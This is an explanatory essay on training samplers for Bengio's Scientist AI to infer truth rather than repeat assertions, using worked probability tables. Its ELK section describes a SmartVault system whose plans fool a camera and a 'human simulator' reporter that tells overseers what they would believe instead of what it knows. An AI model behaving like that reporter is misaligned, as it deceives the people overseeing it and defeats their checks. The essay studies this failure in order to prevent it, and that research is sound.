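# Training a truth-inferring sampler on a world model's posterior or on observed text

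## What the sampler does and the example used throughout

A probabilistic world model assigns a probability to every combination of how the world might be and what someone might observe in it. When the observations are text, the model can treat a sentence as evidence. For example, someone might write "the bridge is closed". Perhaps the bridge is closed, but the writer may also have been mistaken, or may have repeated what a neighbour said. Inference means computing how probable each of these explanations is, given the sentence.

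Doing this exactly takes too long for any model rich enough to describe ordinary text, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it quickly. The network, called an amortized sampler ("sampler" for short), takes a text and returns an explanation, which is a guess at the hidden facts behind the text. Across many guesses for the same text, each explanation should appear with about the probability that the world model assigns to it given that text.

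### Hidden facts, priors and posteriors

A latent variable, or hidden fact, is a quantity that appears in the model but never in the data. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) uses x for the observed text and z for whatever is hidden. Its simplest model draws a hidden category for a sentence, then draws the words from that category's distribution. The prior, p(z), is the probability of drawing a category before seeing any words. The likelihood, p(x | z), is the probability of the words given the category. Multiplying the two gives a joint score, p(z, x), for each explanation of the sentence.

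The posterior, p(z | x), is the probability of each explanation once the text is known. Bayes' rule gives it by dividing each joint score by the sum of all of them:

p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / Σ p(z′) p(x | z′), where the sum runs over every possible explanation z′.

The hidden category in the tutorial's model is in effect a cluster of similar sentences and has nothing to do with truth. To infer whether a claim is true, a world model has to include "the claim is true" among its hidden facts, along with other possible causes of the text.

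### The assertion-truth shortcut

Most text reports what somebody chose to say, and a system that ignores this can go wrong. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, describes a predictor that treats assertions as ground truth and so learns to reproduce confident claims whether or not they are correct. Its example is an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat", where each further copy makes an ordinary language model worse. If the training data instead records who said what and leaves the shape of the Earth to be inferred, the extra copies mostly teach the model about the people who write them.

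The error in the first case is the assertion-truth shortcut, which means treating an assertion as proof that the claim is true. The shortcut is tempting because assertions usually are evidence. People say true things more often than false ones on most subjects, and a system that ignored testimony would learn very little. But an assertion should only change the probability that a claim is true, and repetition makes it hard to judge by how much.

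### Three sources, one claim

In a small example, three sources might assert a claim. The prior probability that the claim is true is 0.5. The prior probability that the sources are independent of one another is also 0.5; otherwise, all three copy a single origin. Each independent source, or the single origin if the sources copy, asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. All three sources then assert the claim.

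Each of the four explanations has a prior of 0.25. Three independent sources must each decide to assert, so their probabilities multiply, while three copies depend only on the origin's decision.

| Explanation | Probability that all three assert | Joint score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, independent | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 0.128 | 33.7% |
| False, independent | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.5% |
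| True, copied | 0.8 | 0.200 | 52.6% |
| False, copied | 0.2 | 0.050 | 13.2% |
| Sum | | 0.380 | 100% |

The claim is therefore false with probability 13.7%. That probability would be 1.5% if we knew the sources were independent and 20% if we knew they had copied, the same as after hearing a single source. The posterior falls between the two because it averages over both possibilities. The sources' agreement also raises the probability of copying from 50% to about 66%, because unanimous agreement is more likely from one origin than from three separate decisions.

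The "false and copied" row holds 13.2 of the 13.7 points of doubt about the claim. It is a minority hypothesis, meaning an explanation with a small but real share of the posterior. A system that loses it ends up very close to the shortcut even if it gets everything else right.

Copying on this scale is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. This is a lower bound, because many copies had partners outside the sample. They also showed language models false claims about invented people, first in one report and then in three identical reprints from different outlets. The reprints raised the share of false claims that Llama 3.2 accepted from 6% to 71%, and the share that phi4 accepted from 21% to 90%. Both are small,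 older models, and a note saying that all three reports came from one wire story hardly changed their answers. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, although it had accepted 64% of them from a single report. That looks like an overcorrection, since three copies of a story provide as much evidence as one.

Other models discount repetition without being told to. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that exact repeats moved most of the models tested much less than the effect of a single message would predict. How much they should discount it is a separate question, and an exact calculation helps answer it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) used a variant of the three-source example: a hidden yes-or-no state, two sources, and three reports from each source, with every report correct 65% of the time. They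 computed the posterior exactly by listing every hidden possibility. When a source's three reports agree, they are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, one if they are pure copies, and 1.7 or 1.3 at the two levels of dependence tested in between.

Shao and colleagues then told current models to count each source once. Where the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases. Their answers moved away from the exact posterior by nearly as much as the rule's own error, so their uninstructed answers in that condition must already have been close to exact. But the models had been told in the prompt how the reports depended on one another. A reader of ordinary news isn't told this and has to infer the copying along with the truth, so both are hidden in the three-source example.

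### Why a network has to guess

Anyone can do a four-row sum on paper, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, so thirty such facts give more than a billion. The number of possible copying arrangements grows even faster as sources are added. The example allows only two arrangements of its three sources, all separate or all from one origin, but three sources can be grouped in five ways and ten sources in 115,975, even without distinguishing who copied whom.

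Kim and colleagues similarly say that listing every value works when a hidden variable can take a modest number of them, but generally fails when the variable is continuous and a neural network generates the text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it is raining, but working out how probable rain is if the grass is wet requires summing over all the other weather that could have wetted it, and over things nobody mentioned, such as whether someone turned on a sprinkler. For language, the hidden facts can be any sentences that might help explain the text, and there is no practical way to go through them all.

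An older way to avoid computing the sum is to run a new search for each text. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard method of this kind, starts from some explanation and repeatedly proposes small random changes to it. It accepts these changes at rates that make it visit each explanation, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that this method can be very slow and inaccurate, especially because it has trouble moving from one group of good explanations to another.

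Amortizing replaces the repeated search with one long training run. The word comes from accounting, where it means spreading a large cost over many later uses. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) contrasts this with the older variational approach, which solves a new optimization problem for each observation to find its approximate distribution. An amortized model takes the observation as input and uses the same parameters for all of them. Once trained, it typically produces an answer for new data in well under a second, as *Posterior SBC* (2025) notes.

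The saving depends on one network being right about many texts. Suppose that two of the three sources assert the claim and the third is silent. If they were copies, all three would have asserted it or all three would have been silent, so the sources must be independent, and the claim is true with probability 80%. The same network has to return 80% for this text and 86.3% for the text in which all three sources assert the claim. It has no table of answers to look up, and with real text, most of its inputs will not have appeared in training. It is also tied to the world model it learned from. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, point out that changing the model often means retraining. Their network avoids this by taking a description of the model as part of its input, but it returns a bell-shaped distribution over numbers, whereas the sampler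 here must return a set of sentences about who copied whom.

Training also needs a measure of how far the sampler's distribution q lies from the posterior p. Two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence recur in this work, and they differ in whose draws do the averaging:

- Forward KL, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) over the posterior; it is infinite if the sampler gives zero probability to anything possible.
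- Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q/p) over the sampler's own draws; it charges little for a hypothesis left out, a tendency known as mode-seeking.

The choice between them is often tied to the choice of training data. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual practice for cases simulated from the model, which is to minimize the forward version. Variational methods, which fit q to the posterior for observed texts, usually minimize the reverse version.

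### Can the shortcut enter through the sampler?

In an early blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio proposed one network, the AI Scientist, that generates theories about the data, and a second that learns to answer questions "using solely the AI Scientist as a teacher". The 2025 paper keeps this division. The world model learns from real data, and the network that answers questions can in principle learn from the world model's simulations alone, although Bengio and colleagues also allow it to learn from real data.

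Training the sampler only on the world model's posterior is attractive because engineers could concentrate their checking on the world model. If the world model keeps "it was said" separate from "it is true", confusion between the two would seem able to arise only there.

It is unclear whether the shortcut can still enter through a sampler that learns only from the world model's posterior. If the world model has no notion of copying, it gives the claim a probability of 98.5%, and a perfect sampler reproduces that mistake. But suppose the world model has all four rows right and gives the claim 86.3%, while the sampler never draws an explanation in which the claim is false. The sampler then returns 100%, the same answer as the shortcut, even though it was not trained on the premise that assertions are true. Whether this can happen depends on how the sampler learns from the posterior: which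 texts it trains on, what its answers are scored against, and which divergence is used to score them.

This matters in practice for Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a predictor that reports what is probably true rather than what people would say. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes writing "X is true" differently from "someone wrote X", so that a user can ask about the first without getting the second. The design includes a sampler, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the Explainer, an amortized network that proposes hidden statements for the predictor to weigh. LawZero, which Bengio founded to build the system, is still developing it, and in July 2026 announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the system's core components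 (LawZero, 2026). One intended use is as a guardrail that blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. Suppose the claim in the example is "this procedure is safe" and the threshold is 5%. The exact posterior gives a 13.7% chance that the claim is false, so a guardrail using it would block the procedure, but one using a sampler that no longer produces the explanations in which the claim is false would allow it.

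## Building a world model that keeps claims apart from facts

The claim in the three-source example has a 13.7% probability of being false only because the model allows for copying. If an engineer left copying out, or didn't use separate variables for "the source asserted it" and "it is true", the same three assertions would lead to very different answers, even with exact inference.

### The same assertions under three models

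All three models below give the claim a prior probability of 0.5. The first is the model used so far, in which the sources may have copied a single origin. The second assumes that each source decides independently whether to assert the claim. The third equates assertion with truth, so a source asserts the claim if and only if it is true.

| World model | Probability of three assertions if the claim is true | If it is false | Overall probability of the text | Claim is false, given the text |
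|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying allowed | 0.656 | 0.104 | 0.38 | 13.7% |
| Independent sources only | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| Assertion equals truth | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |

The third model has the assertion-truth shortcut built in. A perfect sampler for this model never draws an explanation in which the claim is false, because the model gives those explanations no probability. A perfect sampler for the second model draws them 1.5% of the time. More training would only bring a sampler closer to its model's rate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a football referee makes an offside call that is honest but not truthful, because he was in no position to know the truth.

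This text alone is a poor basis for choosing between the models, because the shortcut model gives it the highest probability of the three by assuming that the sources always agree. More claims would show that assumption to be false if the world works as the first model describes. The sources would then split on 24% of claims, with some asserting and others staying silent. The shortcut model gives a split zero probability, so the first split would rule it out. The independent model predicts splits on 48% of claims, twice too many. Evidence against it would accumulate more slowly, favoring the first model by about 0.18 bits per claim on average (one bit doubles the odds).

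This only works if the data shows when people said nothing, and collected text rarely does. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues include variables for which statements got into the dataset, so a causal model can in principle account for the gaps. But the gaps still make splits harder to see, and those splits are the evidence against the shortcut.

### The 2025 split and what became of it

In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design, the world model generates theories, which are causal hypotheses that explain the observations, and weights them by their posterior probability. The inference machine, the network that answers questions, approximates the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. It serves as the sampler, but it returns the probability of an answer rather than an explanation.

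The main reason given for the split is that rules tend to be much simpler to describe than the skill of applying them. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while playing Go well takes a large neural network. A world model should therefore need relatively little real data, and its simulations can supply the rest of the training data. Its theories are also readable statements about causes and effects, which makes them easier to check.

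The prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. A theory that allows copying is longer than one that doesn't. If describing the copying mechanism takes ten more bits, then at 0.18 bits per claim it takes about 57 claims of the same kind to make up the difference. A subject with thousands of recorded claims easily has enough, but one with a dozen may not. The shortcut has the shortest description of all, because it includes neither an error rate nor a copying mechanism.

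In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues change how the two components are trained. They describe a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and estimates the statement's posterior probability. The target is P(· | D), a prior over causal models and their variables conditioned on a dataset D. The prior, the class of causal models it covers and the form of the data now determine the correct answer. Together they serve as a world model, although no separate network has that name. The Explainer, which proposes the hidden statements, is trained alongside the Predictor.

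The paper requires that at least one causal model in the class be correct (Requirement 3.11). It supports this by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, on the grounds that any known scientific model could be written that way. Copying would qualify too, since a short program can describe it. Enough data could then correct the independent model's error, which would remain if a designer had fixed the model by hand. The requirement doesn't specify how much data is enough.

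### Recording who said what

A step called contextualization turns each piece of raw text into one of two kinds of record. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and time. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. The two kinds have visibly different syntax, and the Predictor trains only on these records (Requirement 3.25).

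Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which claims in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025, which is true however the Earth moves. Whether the Earth accelerates upward becomes a hidden variable, and the model should give the claim a negligible probability because it fits badly with the rest of the data. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point with Ptolemy, who did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, although it does not.

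The format also handles text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" has a truth value. Bengio and colleagues argue that the procedure doesn't have to take a side on whether moral statements can be true, since everybody can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong", whatever they think of the statement itself. That seems right for recording statements, but it doesn't settle how the Predictor should answer when somebody asks whether torture is wrong, and the paper limits its accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value.

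The line between the two kinds of record is less clear. The paper's own example of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is a conclusion from many measurements. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat the scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. Few readers would dispute either example, but somebody has to decide which conclusions are secure enough to count as facts. A mistake here does more harm than an ordinary labelling error, because the framework assumes that only true statements enter as observations, and the posterior treats every factual record as certain.

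If the contextualizer in the three-source example records just one of the three assertions as "the claim is true" instead of "source A said the claim", the probability that the claim is false drops from 13.7% to 0%, and the first model gives the same answer as the shortcut. Repetition makes this error more likely. If each report has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being misrecorded, a claim that appears in a thousand documents has a 63% chance of entering the data as a fact at least once. Repeating "the Earth is flat" often enough could therefore make the model treat it as a fact, which contextualization was meant to prevent.

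The paper acknowledges rare errors of this kind. It has the contextualizer file anything doubtful as a communication act, and recommends data-quality checks and more abstention where safety is at stake. A world model could also include filing errors among its hidden causes, so that a single misfiled record would count as strong evidence instead of proof.

Nobody can yet say how often a real contextualizer would mislabel statements, because Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization "solely at the level of requirements" and give no algorithm for it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, the host suggested a quick first version in which language models would label who said what and, with some human oversight, draft a list of uncontroversial, verified facts. Bengio answered that this was exactly the plan. This is a sensible start, but the labelling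 models would have learned from ordinary text in which nobody had separated claims from facts. If a labeller favoured reprinted claims, as Metales and colleagues found in two small models, it would be most likely to mislabel the claims that people repeat most.

### Forcing the question of truth

A network trained only on records of the form "source S said X", even flawless ones, might become very good at predicting who says what without ever representing whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore add Requirement 4.6, which says that when a query involves a communication act asserting X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the act. The Predictor must give that variable a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the explanation accounts for the record.

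Requirement 4.6 matters most where nobody has measured anything. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this covers most of the topics we would like to ask about, such as what people want, psychology and history. The data in these areas consist of people's statements, which often contradict one another. Ordinary training on those statements would produce no learning signal for "X is true", because that variable never appears in the data. Under the requirement, every assertion of X provides some signal for it.

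In the three-source example, Requirement 4.6 guarantees that the list of explanations has rows in which the claim is true and rows in which it is false, but it doesn't guarantee the rows for copying. The 2025 paper deliberately leaves the other causes of a statement, such as the author's intentions, for the system to learn, and the 2026 paper leaves them to the Explainer. A system could therefore satisfy the requirement, consider only explanations in which the sources are independent, and report that the claim is false with probability 1.5%.

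The metadata should help identify claims with a common origin. If three outlets publish nearly the same sentence within half an hour, a common origin is a natural guess, and the records contain the names and times that support it. But a timestamp only shows who published first. A person or some part of the system still has to propose the common origin as an explanation, and the paper has no counterpart to Requirement 4.6 that makes this step mandatory.

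### When a shared fact explains more than repetition

Including "X is true" among the possible explanations is of little use if the posterior gives it negligible weight. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, factual variables (properties of the world other than acts of communication) will typically be central to the causal models that dominate the posterior.

Bengio and colleagues support this with an argument about compression. A theory has high posterior probability if it is short and gives the observed data a high probability, which together mean that it describes the data in few bits. People's beliefs generally have causes in the world, so a theory that includes those causes should predict what people say better than one that takes the statements as given. One fact can also explain statements in many contexts, while a theory without it has to account for each context separately.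 Facts also constrain one another. Two people can make contradictory claims, but the claims can't both be true, so settling one fact affects which others the theory can include.

Unanimous repetition is a poor case for this argument. In the three-source example, copying is already the likelier explanation. Each additional source that agrees costs the independent explanation another factor of 0.8 and costs the copying explanation nothing. With ten unanimous sources, the probability of copying reaches 90% and the claim is false with probability 18%, which is higher than with three sources. With more sources still, the figure approaches 20%, the value for a single source. (The independent model, given the same ten assertions, puts the chance of falsehood at about one in a million.)

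This supports part of what LawZero says about an internet flooded with repeated claims. If a model allows for sources copying each other, repetition doesn't keep raising a claim's probability. But the model doesn't reject the claim either, and gives all the copies together the weight of one source. To get from 20% to near certainty that the Earth isn't flat, the model needs other evidence. Bengio makes the same point in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he says the better explanation is that a group of people have false beliefs, because this agrees with everything else we know about the planet.

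A shared fact is a much better explanation when the statements differ. Suppose a bridge may have closed. The bus company announces a diversion, a shopkeeper complains about lost trade, a school warns that pupils will be late, a cyclist asks for another route, and the council advertises a repair contract. None of them copied another's words. Let each report have probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open, with even odds beforehand. The five reports then have a probability of 0.164 under the shared fact, compared with 0.031 under five unrelated causes that are each as likely as not to produce their report. The shared fact makes the five reports about 5 times as probable, and it would make ten such reports about 55 times as probable. That gain easily outweighs the few bits needed to state the fact once, provided that the links from the fact to each report don't take too many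 bits to describe.

But suppose the bridge is open and the whole town believes it is closed. The bus company still diverts its buses and the shopkeeper still loses trade. If the false belief produces each report with the same probability as a real closure would, it explains all five reports equally well, and no amount of similar text can distinguish the two. The calculation favours a common cause, and a widespread false belief can be one. Such a belief also counts as a factual variable in the sense of Assumption 4.10, because what people believe is a property of the world. The assumption could therefore hold in full while the posterior is wrong about the bridge.

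Compression can favour the shortcut, as an even simpler case shows. Suppose that all sources on a subject always copy one origin, which asserts true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2. If half the claims are true, all the sources assert half the claims and none asserts the other half. A model in which assertion equals truth gives every possible text the same probability as this copying model does, but it implies that asserted claims are never false, while in the copying model they are false 20% of the time. A prior that favours shorter models gives more weight to the one in which assertion equals truth, because it needs no error rate. Contextualization doesn't rule this out, because a model can have separate variables for "S said X" and "X" and still include the rule that S says X exactly when X is true.

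Only evidence from outside the chain of copies can break the tie. An independent check of an asserted claim has a 20% chance of finding it false, and one false claim rules out the shortcut. Ten checks would rule it out with probability 89%. So the compression argument works best where statements come from people with separate access to the facts, and where those facts have consequences in several places, at least some of which would not follow from mere belief. It is weakest for claims that people mostly learn from one another and nobody checks.

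Some experimental evidence bears on the general idea that training favours truth because truth is easier to compress. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The paper measured the share of probability a model gave to the correct solution, relative to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

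When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, while the three smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model showed a preference, and scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. They were below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the score fell from 55% to 43% when the choice of wrong answer followed a learnable pattern.

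This looks like the rumour problem again, where coherent falsehoods survive but scattered errors do not. Krestnikov also tried to show directly that compression was responsible by making a false rule progressively longer. If so, the preference for the correct answer should have grown, but it didn't. One false rule, built differently, did lose to the truth, with the correct solution scoring 55.6%, a result the paper does not fully explain.

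The experiment differs considerably from Scientist AI, however. These models predict text and have no required truth variables, and each problem stands alone, so a wrong answer has no consequences elsewhere that might reveal the error. Bengio and colleagues' argument relies on such consequences. The results still count against any version of the argument in which a model favors the truth simply because it is true.

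Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) report a contrasting result in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones. This shared truth variable improved its predictions of later text because one statement's truth helps to predict the next. Real text has some of this structure, since a careful author tends to be careful throughout. Text on a subject where reliable and unreliable sources repeat the same claims would have less of it.

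### What "X is true" comes to mean

Even if the posterior gives factual variables a central role, labeling a variable "the bridge is closed" doesn't ensure that it means the bridge is closed. In the three-source example, we can swap the meanings of "true" and "false", so that sources assert false claims with probability 0.8 and true ones with probability 0.2. Every text keeps the same probability, but the claim is now false with probability 86.3%. A learner that saw only assertions, and whose prior didn't favor honest sources over dishonest ones, would have no grounds for choosing between the two readings.

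Assumption 4.11 covers this gap. Under this assumption, the Predictor will have semantic coverage if it has enough contextualized data and computation. Semantic coverage means that the Predictor doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically justify doing so. If a statement remains ambiguous, the ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer.

Bengio and colleagues propose semantic anchoring as the mechanism. The same words name the hidden fact and the content of the claims about it, so the most compact way to represent the data is to learn one meaning and use it for both. That meaning has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, logical consequences and measurements, as well as claims by many authors in many fields. A variable with a deviant meaning might explain some of the records, but the theory would need extra bits to describe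 how it behaves in the others.

Measurements are particularly good anchors. Among claims that a single source has asserted and somebody has then measured, about eight in ten turn out true under the ordinary reading, and two in ten under the exchanged reading. If eight of ten measured claims turn out true, the odds against the exchanged reading are about 4,000 to 1. Once measurements support the ordinary reading for claims about bridges and temperatures, the structure of language gives some reason to expect that "is true" works the same way in a sentence about somebody's motives.

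The variable could pass this test and still have a subtly different meaning, such as "a well-informed person would say X". Well-informed people mostly accept measurements where they exist, so this reading agrees with the intended one there. The two readings differ where experts share an error or nobody has checked, and the data there contain little that could distinguish them. The expert-opinion reading takes a few extra bits to specify if the theory already has a simple notion of truth, but it might save bits elsewhere by predicting what experts write. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

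This is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to report what it has worked out about the world instead of what a person would believe. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly mitigates the problem. They present Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11 as unproven premises that need empirical validation, and suggest checks such as asking about the same claim in factual and in communication-act form. Their condition that the data become informative in the limit doesn't solve the rest of the problem, because it guarantees only that the dataset will eventually reveal whatever observable variables can reveal about the causal model, and they class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable.

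The paper also specifies that the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, because the guarantees rely on a network trained only on contextualized data. Early versions may well break this rule. The short-term plan in the 2025 paper is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a first "scrappy system" would probably not satisfy all the mathematical conditions. Such a system would start with whatever habits it had learned in its original training about how people's statements relate to the facts, and the new syntax would have to override them. Bengio and colleagues treat experiments of this kind as evidence about how their approach compares with others, not as cases that their guarantees cover.

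## Choosing where training cases and target answers come from

"Trained on text" can describe two procedures. In both, the network reads real text and training compares its output with a target answer, but the target comes from different sources. When a language model reads an article, the target is what the author wrote next. A sampler can read the same article while the world model supplies the target, and training then doesn't reward it for agreeing with the article.

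The training cases, which are the texts the network reads, can also be real or simulated, so there are four combinations.

| | Target from text or human labels | Target from the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | Next-token training; training on human truth labels | Reverse KL; trajectory balance |
| Simulated cases | Continuing simulated text; human labels on simulated cases | Sleep phase |

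Next-token training teaches a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text written by people. Training on truth labels teaches it to predict whether a person will mark a claim as true. In the sleep phase, the world model draws hidden facts and generates a text from them, and the sampler learns to recover those facts from the text. With reverse KL and trajectory balance, the sampler usually reads a real text and proposes explanations, and the world model's joint scores determine how much probability each explanation should get. These two objectives also work on simulated text, so the table only shows where people normally use them.

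The assertion-truth shortcut can enter directly only in the left-hand column, where a network scores well by agreeing with what people say. Simulating the cases doesn't help, because a network that learns to continue simulated articles learns what the simulated authors say, even if the world model recorded which claims were false.

### Predicting the next assertion

Suppose a network has learned from a great deal of text produced in the way the three-source example describes. It reads that three sources assert the claim, and has to predict whether a fourth will do the same. If the sources copy one origin, the fourth is certain to assert it. If they are independent, the fourth asserts it with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Weighting these by the posterior gives

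0.6579 × 1 + 0.3368 × 0.8 + 0.0053 × 0.2 = 0.928.

The fourth source will therefore assert the claim with probability 92.8%, while the claim is true with probability 86.3%. This gap is small, but it grows with repetition, and much more so if the claim was unlikely to begin with. The last row below uses a prior probability of 0.1, which might suit a popular myth.

| What the network has read | Next source asserts the claim | Claim is true |
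|---|---|---|
| Three assertions, prior 0.5 | 92.8% | 86.3% |
| Ten assertions, prior 0.5 | 98.1% | 81.9% |
| Three assertions, prior 0.1 | 95.0% | 41.2% |

Lowering the prior moves the two figures in opposite directions. Three independent sources would rarely all assert a false claim, so when the claim is probably false, agreement among three sources is stronger evidence of copying, and the probability of copying rises from 66% to 82%. Copying makes a further assertion more likely but provides little evidence about whether the claim is true.

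Every figure in the middle column is correct. For the fourth source, 95.0% is a better prediction than 41.2%. The mistake is to read 95.0% as the probability that the myth is true. More data and a larger network won't remove this mistake, because a perfect text predictor still gives 95.0%.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor trained to match the world model's posterior can also serve as a language model if it is close to that target. For each possible next token, it can estimate the probability of the statement that the text continues with that token. Its next-token probabilities and its probabilities for other statements then come from the same posterior.

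Krestnikov's experiments with fixed false rules show that a model trained on text closely matches the share of correct solutions in that text. When the training data gave only correct solutions to a set of arithmetic problems, the 86-million-parameter model gave those solutions 99.7% of the probability it assigned to the correct and possible wrong answers together. Adding a rule-based wrong solution to every problem cut that share to between 51% and 56%, close to the 50% of solutions in the data that were correct.

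A text predictor may still carry information about truth internally, as the small transformer trained by Ravfogel and colleagues did. They also checked whether falsehoods cluster in real text, using news articles whose events annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. But the annotations are a rough guide to false claims, because an article can accurately report that something never happened.

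In the three-source example, a network that predicts the next assertion correctly after every possible text must compute something equivalent to the four-row table. The 86.3% may then be recoverable from its internal state, but the training doesn't make the network output it. One remedy is to have people label some claims as true or false and train the network to match their labels.

### Human labels and the human simulator

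*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this remedy may fail. Its example is the SmartVault, a building in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans produce such footage by tampering with the camera or swapping the diamond for a fake.

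A predictor that predicts such footage correctly must in some way represent the tampering. So the engineers add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow.

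Two reporters fit those labels equally well. The direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. They give the same answers wherever people are right, but differ when the tampering is too subtle for anyone to notice, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

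Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two would result from training. If the labellers ever make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. They set such mistakes aside for most of their report, since the problem exists even with perfect labels. But mistakes are likely to be common for claims in ordinary text.

The three assertions in the running example play the same role as the camera footage. Suppose raters see three outlets assert a claim, assume the outlets are independent, and mark the claim as true every time. The claim is false in 13.7% of these cases, but the labels don't show this. A reporter that answers 86.3% has a loss of 0.21 bits per label, while one that simulates the raters and answers 100% has no loss. If the raters checked half the claims and trusted the sources on the rest, the best-scoring answer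 would be 93.2%.

A label-trained network predicts what a rater will mark, just as a next-token network predicts what an author will write, so it is an error to read either prediction as a truth judgment. Labels will still often be the better target, because raters are usually more careful than authors.

Training on labels from independent checks rewards predictions that match how often claims are actually true, whatever the raters believe. These labels can also show that the world model is wrong, but there aren't many of them. In a November 2025 talk, Bengio said that verified facts wouldn't provide much training data on their own, which is partly why his design makes the system consider "X is true" as a cause of each assertion of X.

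A sampler that sometimes returns "false" is not necessarily safer than a reporter that always gives one answer, because the sampler's answers can vary and still have the wrong frequencies. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, and gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed and draw a possible world from the human simulator's posterior. In the three-source example, such a reporter would return "false" 1.5% of the time, just as a rater who assumed independence would.

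Bengio's design solves this problem only in part. In the worst case he described in the same talk, the system would label as true only what people could have deduced and label the rest "unknown", even where it had more information. That would be much less dangerous than a human simulator, which gives confident answers wherever people would. But the argument holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and only for statements that have a definite answer. To apply it to an uncertain claim, Bengio would ask about a statement such as "the probability is between 0.8 and 0.9", which is itself true or false. In the three-source example, that statement is true of the posterior, but showing this still requires the row in which the claim is false and copied.

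### Unlimited cases from a compact model

Once the world model supplies the target answers, an engineer still has to choose which texts to train the sampler on. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu argue for letting the world model supply those texts too.

Like the 2025 design, theirs pairs a compact world model with a large sampler. They argue here that this helps avoid overfitting, because real data is limited and a large network can fit chance patterns in it. A language model uses one network as both world model and sampler, so a network big enough to search well may learn a needlessly complicated account of the world.

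Separating the two removes this conflict. Engineers can query the world model for as many "fake" examples as their computing budget allows. Bengio and Hu conclude that large networks can then do the inference "without fear of them overfitting". The world model in the three-source example has only four probabilities to learn, yet it can generate any number of texts and list the hidden facts behind each one.

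An experiment with images supports the diagnosis. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, studied variational autoencoders, which pair a model that generates data from hidden variables with a network that infers those variables. When the two were trained for long enough on handwritten digits, they did steadily worse on new digits. To find out which was responsible, Zhang and colleagues froze the generating model and retrained only the inference network on the test images. This removed most of the deterioration, so most of the overfitting was in the inference network.

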